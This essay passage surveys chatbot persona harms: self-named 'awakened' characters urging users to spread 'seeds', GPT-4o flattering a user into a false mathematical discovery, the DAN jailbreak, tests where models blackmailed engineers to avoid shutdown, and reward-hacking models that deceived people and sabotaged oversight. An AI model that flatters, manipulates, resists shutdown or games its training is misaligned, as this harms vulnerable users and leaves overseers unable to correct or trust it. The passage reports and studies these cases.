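In 2025, characters that were affectionate instead of threatening began to appear in long conversations. Adele Lopez described many examples in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay published that September on the forum LessWrong. Users, mostly of GPT-4o, reported that their chatbot had awakened and taken a name. These characters wrote about spirals, recursion and hidden truths. Some encouraged their users to publish manifestos or to share "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chats. Lopez calls the pattern parasitic because it seemed to spread while harming the user, though she doesn't claim that a model planned it.

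The language resembles the bliss state, but a person was taking part in these conversations, choosing which replies to encourage and which to post.

Other users came to believe things about the world rather than about the chatbot. Understanding AI describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had used ChatGPT for years for everyday things like recipes. In May 2025 he asked it about pi and remarked that science seemed to take a "2D approach to a 4D world". GPT-4o called this incredibly insightful. The New York Times reported that over the next three weeks he became convinced he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He began to let go of this belief after another chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him the discovery was very unlikely to be real.

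Au Yeung and colleagues tried to study this more systematically in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). They ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which an invented user's delusion gradually deepened. The models offered some kind of safety advice in only about a third of the turns that called for it, and did worse when the user expressed the delusion indirectly. Because the users were scripted, they couldn't react to good advice, and the study can't show whether a real person would have become ill.

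A more basic limitation of transcript collections is that they can't show how common the problem is. Two hundred alarming conversations might come from a total of ten thousand or a hundred million, and the posts would look the same. People also share the strangest parts, often without the system prompt or the chatbot's stored memories of earlier chats. Estimating how common the problem is requires a sample of conversations that weren't chosen because someone found them remarkable.

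OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 70,000 people for every 100 million users. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own classifier and counts vulnerable users, many of whom would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many people the chatbot has harmed. Measuring that would require following users over time and comparing those who had different experiences with the chatbot.

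### Is it only a performance?

One objection is that many of these cases were performances that users asked for. In December 2022, ChatGPT users began pasting in a prompt about DAN, a character who could "do anything now" and had no rules. They knew they were writing a part. The SupremacyAGI users mostly knew it too, and screenshots of the threats became a joke. The findings of Sturgeon and colleagues also support the objection, since a prompted character barely changed what the model's activations represented as true. Copilot's threats don't show that it secretly wanted to rule anyone.

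But the objection is about what a model is really like, and that matters little to the people affected. DAN gave people real illicit content, and its instructions worked just as well even though the character was invented. Brooks never asked for role-play. He asked several times whether the idea was sound, and the character that answered flattered him. The people Grok insulted hadn't prompted it at all.

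Whether a model is only playing a character matters even less once it can act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were fictional, and a model may well have been continuing a familiar story about a cornered AI. But if it had been using a real email account, it would have sent a real threat by continuing the story in the same way.

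A model that sounds safe in conversation can still act harmfully. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers in which a model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Standard alignment training made it behave safely in chats, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw something similar on a smaller scale. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but it deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight.
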